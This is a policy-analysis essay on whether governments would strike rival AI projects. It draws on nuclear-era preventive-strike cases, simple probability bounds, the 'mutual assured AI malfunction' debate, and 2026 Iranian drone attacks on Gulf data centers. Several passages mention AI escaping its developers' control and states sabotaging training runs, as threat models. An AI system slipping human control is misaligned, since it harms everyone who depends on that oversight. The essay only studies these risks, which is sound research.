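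The think tank's own report gives reasons to doubt that the loss would be large enough. CNAS (2026) argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate its rival, because it might fail to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence. It also lists loss of control over the AI as one way AGI could change the balance of power. A state could have these doubts and still prepare for a strike.

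Whether China would attack also depends on what its leaders believe about AI. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. It might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. A Chinese government that held these views would have little reason to attack American data centers, but good reason to keep spying on the companies that run them. However, IAPS also expects China to follow American progress closely, so its leaders could change their minds quickly if the technology advanced faster than they expected.

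## How far the record can be extended to AI competition

The nuclear record contains only a small number of decisions about reactors and bombs, which may be too few to forecast decisions about data centers. Leaders may also come to fear AI more than they feared any bomb, and an AI effort can extend into countries that lack the protection a great power has.

### Six cases without a strike

The eight cases compared earlier, in which states held back from striking a nuclear program, involve six pairs of countries. The United States considered attacking the Soviet Union, China and North Korea. The Soviet Union threatened China, Egypt planned to attack Israel, and India planned to attack Pakistan.

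Suppose that a government in this position goes ahead with some fixed probability p. The chance that six independent governments all hold back is then (1 − p)⁶. If p were 50 percent, this would happen less than 2 percent of the time. If p were 20 percent, it would happen about a quarter of the time, so six refusals would be no great surprise. A common convention is to reject any value of p that would produce the observed record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value left is

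p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

Six refusals are therefore compatible with a strike rate as high as 39 percent, though a best guess would be lower. Someone who began by thinking every rate equally likely would now expect a strike about one time in eight.

The limit depends heavily on which cases count.

| Cases counted | Number | Strikes | Upper limit on the strike rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six pairs | 6 | 0 | 39 percent |
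| Only targets known to have nuclear weapons | 3 | 0 | 63 percent |
| The same, if the Soviet threat of 1969 was a bluff | 2 | 0 | 78 percent |
| All six pairs plus Iran | 7 | 1 | 52 percent |

It would take 59 independent cases without a strike to bring the limit down to 5 percent.

The six cases are not independent, either. The United States was the potential attacker in three of them, and five arose during the Cold War, when an attack on one country could easily draw in a superpower. If a single cause explains several refusals, they are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. The six were also selected because no strike followed, which guarantees a strike rate of zero. Iran could do serious harm in return and was still attacked, so a group defined by the target's power to retaliate has to include it.

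The count leaves out all the years in which nuclear-armed rivals never seriously considered a strike. Those years support the original argument, but there is no obvious way to turn them into a number of cases.

Even if a strike is unlikely in any one crisis, the overall risk grows if the AI race produces several. At 10 percent per crisis, the chance of at least one strike in five crises is 41 percent. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that predicting decisions to go to war may be among the hardest problems even for AGI, partly because historical data is so scarce.

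The count by itself shows only that leaders who consider such a strike do not usually carry it out. The claim that a strike is unlikely in a race for AI has to rest on why leaders held back, and on whether those reasons would still persuade them.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world through superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. They reason that a rival's success would threaten other states' survival because the rival could either use its AI to dominate them or lose control of it, in which case the AI itself would be the danger.

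Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the most dangerous point is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. The first country to reach it might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. They also think AI projects are easy to disrupt, because the largest data centers are too big and hot to put underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

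Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar prediction in *The Manhattan Trap*. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive, as people who want the United States to race for it believe. To be decisive, it would have to undermine nuclear deterrence. A rival that expected this would want to attack before the project was finished, while its own nuclear weapons could still deter the United States. It could not hope to survive an all-out nuclear war, but it might think that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war, because the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange. They see few reasons a rival would not attack. It might not understand what was at stake, it might not know about the project (though they think the project's size would prevent secrecy), or it might expect to win the race itself.

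This challenges the narrower version of premise 3, that governments give up a strike when they expect to be unable to contain the retaliation. Katzke and Futerman describe an attacker that expects to contain it. The United States seems to have wrongly expected to contain Iran's retaliation in 2026. But their argument assumes that one state could gain a decisive advantage, and they accept that this would not happen if AI improved gradually, because other states could keep up.

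Much of the predicted sabotage would not contradict the nuclear record, because it would stop short of an open strike. Hendrycks and colleagues envisage states starting with covert operations to spoil a training run and attacking physically only as a last resort. Rivals could sabotage each other's AI projects for years without an open strike, much as someone attacked Iraq's reactor project for two years before Israel sent aircraft. However, *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

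In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) uses game theory to support the prediction of sabotage. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they cooperated. In the model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse, while shared dangers such as misuse of AI could make cooperation possible.

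How far such a result applies depends on the payoffs. Suppose each side gets 3 points if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim gets 1. (These numbers are invented, not Root's.) Each side then gains a point by sabotaging, whatever the other does. If sabotage also brought retaliation with an expected loss of more than one point, both sides would do better to refrain. The nuclear cases are mainly evidence about the size of that loss, which modelers have to assume.

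### What the critics say

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND responded to the proposal in March 2025, and Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They doubt that either country could hit enough targets without nuclear weapons, or that intelligence on a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war. In their view, each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

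They also argue that the threat may not deter anyone. A government that gives in loses its AI program, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it has little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still push a determined rival away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection. They add that if the rival rejected every demand, other states would at least learn its intentions. The nuclear cases support the critics on deterrence, since years of Egyptian threats did not stop Israel's program and years of Israeli and American threats did not stop Iran's.

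The lack of a clear trigger is a more serious problem. In 1981 and 2007 Israel knew that it had to strike before fuel went into the reactor. An intelligence recursion would take place inside computers that look the same from outside whatever they are doing. Poor visibility is Jason Ross Arnold's main objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers. David Abecassis thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to him that most projections put it at months to years.

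The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *Refining MAIM* that stable deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond when a rival crosses it. It finds that the MAIM proposal does not meet the necessary conditions. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work too. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. This is weak evidence that vague threats deter, since rivals may have had other reasons not to launch such an attack.

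Hendrycks and Khoja also object to judging their proposal by the standards of nuclear deterrence. They compare it instead to American "preemption" of Iran's nuclear program, which in the terms used here is prevention. Iran is a poor model for a strike on China or the United States because it had no nuclear weapons. The aftermath is also discouraging, because the more stable versions of the proposal require each side to see what the other is doing, and the attack on Iran ended inspections at the most important sites. Iraq likewise hid its weapons work after it was attacked in 1981. Large data centers would be harder to hide than centrifuges, but a government that had lost one of them to an attack would have a strong reason to try.

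Other critics doubt that the feared power shift will happen. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Oscar Delaney of IAPS question whether one country could gain a decisive lead. According to Hendrycks and Khoja's summary, their evidence is that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would justify an attack. If he is right, Powell's theory of sudden power shifts also predicts less danger. Mazarr saw no sign that either government was thinking about a sudden defeat, but he accepts that this could change if a clear threshold appeared.

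He proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and that each protect its own by spreading them out, hardening them and building in spare capacity. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience over winning the race or slowing it. Resilience reduces what a strike would achieve, so it discourages even a government that does not fear retaliation from attacking.

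Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme of opinion on how likely preventive war is, and the RAND study by Burdette and others at the low extreme. The nuclear cases give some reason to lean toward the low end. Kennedy reportedly thought a nuclear-armed China "intolerable", but the United States accepted one. Governments may say they will never accept a rival's new weapon and then accept it when they see what an attack would involve.

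The original argument therefore still holds for open strikes on a great power's homeland, unless leaders become convinced both that a decisive advantage is near and that they can keep a war limited. It is less reassuring about countries that are far behind in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, with its weak AI industry, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Russia would have little to fear from retaliation against its data centers, but a nuclear war would be as dangerous for it as for anyone else.

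### Iran's attacks on data centers

If states attack only weak, non-nuclear targets, the danger to an AI effort may be mostly to its facilities and suppliers outside the great powers. American companies own data centers in the Gulf, and Taiwan makes much of the world's advanced chips. Neither the Gulf states nor Taiwan has nuclear weapons, and a stronger enemy could strike their facilities from the air.

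Iranian drones hit American-owned data centers in the Gulf the day after the war began in February 2026. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), Amazon said that two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby damaged a third, in Bahrain. The attacks damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. The guards, fences and cameras that Amazon uses to keep intruders out were no use against drones. Fortune (2026) reports that these are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centers.

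The damage lasted, although the early disruption had seemed limited. *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article published by Hindustan Times, reported that Amazon's facilities in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline after more than six months. More than 130 computing services remained disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, and Amazon had restored only five at each site. Some customers lost data permanently, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

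Iran's later claims are less reliable. Xinhua's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said in early April that they had destroyed the center. In July the Guards said cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's "central data infrastructure" there. Neither Amazon nor American or Bahraini officials had responded to the July claim when Euronews (2026) reported it. The two statements may refer to different buildings, but the Guards have obvious reasons to exaggerate.

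None of Iran's stated reasons for the attacks concerned stopping AI development. An Iranian news agency quoted by Fortune said the March attack in Bahrain was meant to identify the centers' role in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The American military uses Amazon's cloud, including to run Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence work, though no outsider has established whether the attacks affected that use. The Guards described the April attack as revenge for assassinations and called the companies "espionage" firms. NDTV's *Iran Claims It Attacked Amazon Data Centre In Bahrain* also reports Iran's general position that it may hit any facility the United States uses for strikes against Iran.

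The choice of targets also suggests ordinary wartime motives. Iran hit general cloud-computing sites, which are much smaller than the centers companies now build for AI. Mueller distinguishes preventive attacks on AI from attacks on AI facilities in wars that began for other reasons, and Iran's attacks were clearly of the second kind.

The attacks may still have slowed the growth of AI in the region. OpenAI had agreed to take one gigawatt of a planned 5-gigawatt complex in the Emirates, which would cost at least $50 billion to build and equip by the Hindustan Times article's estimate. By September OpenAI had still not signed a lease, and the deal appeared to have stalled. But Amazon and Microsoft still plan to open data centers in Saudi Arabia this year, and Microsoft is building one in Abu Dhabi. Emirati officials have discussed adding drone defenses and even putting data centers underground,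 which would make them much more expensive.

### Would anyone strike a third country in peacetime?

A data center in a weaker country is easier to attack than one in the United States, but destroying it may achieve little. If a country's computing capacity doubles every year, as assumed earlier, losing a site with 5 percent of that capacity would set the country back about four weeks. A strike would be more useful if the site were training the most advanced model, so companies have a reason to train such models at home.

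The attacker would also have to consider who owned the site. If China attacked an American data center in the Emirates, the Emirates could do little in return, but the United States could do a great deal. The nearest nuclear precedent is Osirak, where Israel destroyed a French-built reactor and killed a French engineer. France, a nuclear power, did not retaliate, but it had already sold the reactor, while an American company would lose its own property and perhaps its employees. The Emirates' weakness would matter less than the United States' willingness to fight for a facility in another country.

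Chip factories in Taiwan are a more tempting target because so much of the world's AI depends on them. Taiwan is clearly weaker than China and has no defense treaty with the United States, so it fits the profile of the states that have suffered preventive strikes. China still has strong reasons not to bomb the factories just to slow American AI. It wants to rule the island, its own industry buys Taiwanese chips, and an attack might bring the United States into a war. The factories are more likely to be damaged in a war over Taiwan itself. Mueller notes that such a war could also lead China and the United States to attack each other's AI sectors.

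The argument from the nuclear record should therefore apply only to the part of a great power's AI effort that is in its homeland. The record suggests that sites abroad may be at risk, but it doesn't support a firm prediction, because every peacetime strike was on the host country's own program.

### What Iran adds to the argument

Iran's missiles did not deter the United States and Israel from attacking it. A country without nuclear weapons therefore could not rely on missiles and drones to protect its data centers if a stronger enemy thought it could withstand the retaliation.

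Iran's response also shows how retaliation could spread to AI. Its drones could not stop the American bombing, but they put two commercial data-center sites largely out of action for months in countries that had not started the war. China could do far more damage to American facilities abroad, and the United States could do the same to Chinese ones, without either using nuclear weapons. A great power could therefore credibly threaten to retaliate for a limited attack on its AI program.

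That should make a limited attack less attractive, because the target might be able to retaliate without starting a nuclear war. But it could also make leaders more willing to start trading such attacks, if they thought neither side would use nuclear weapons.
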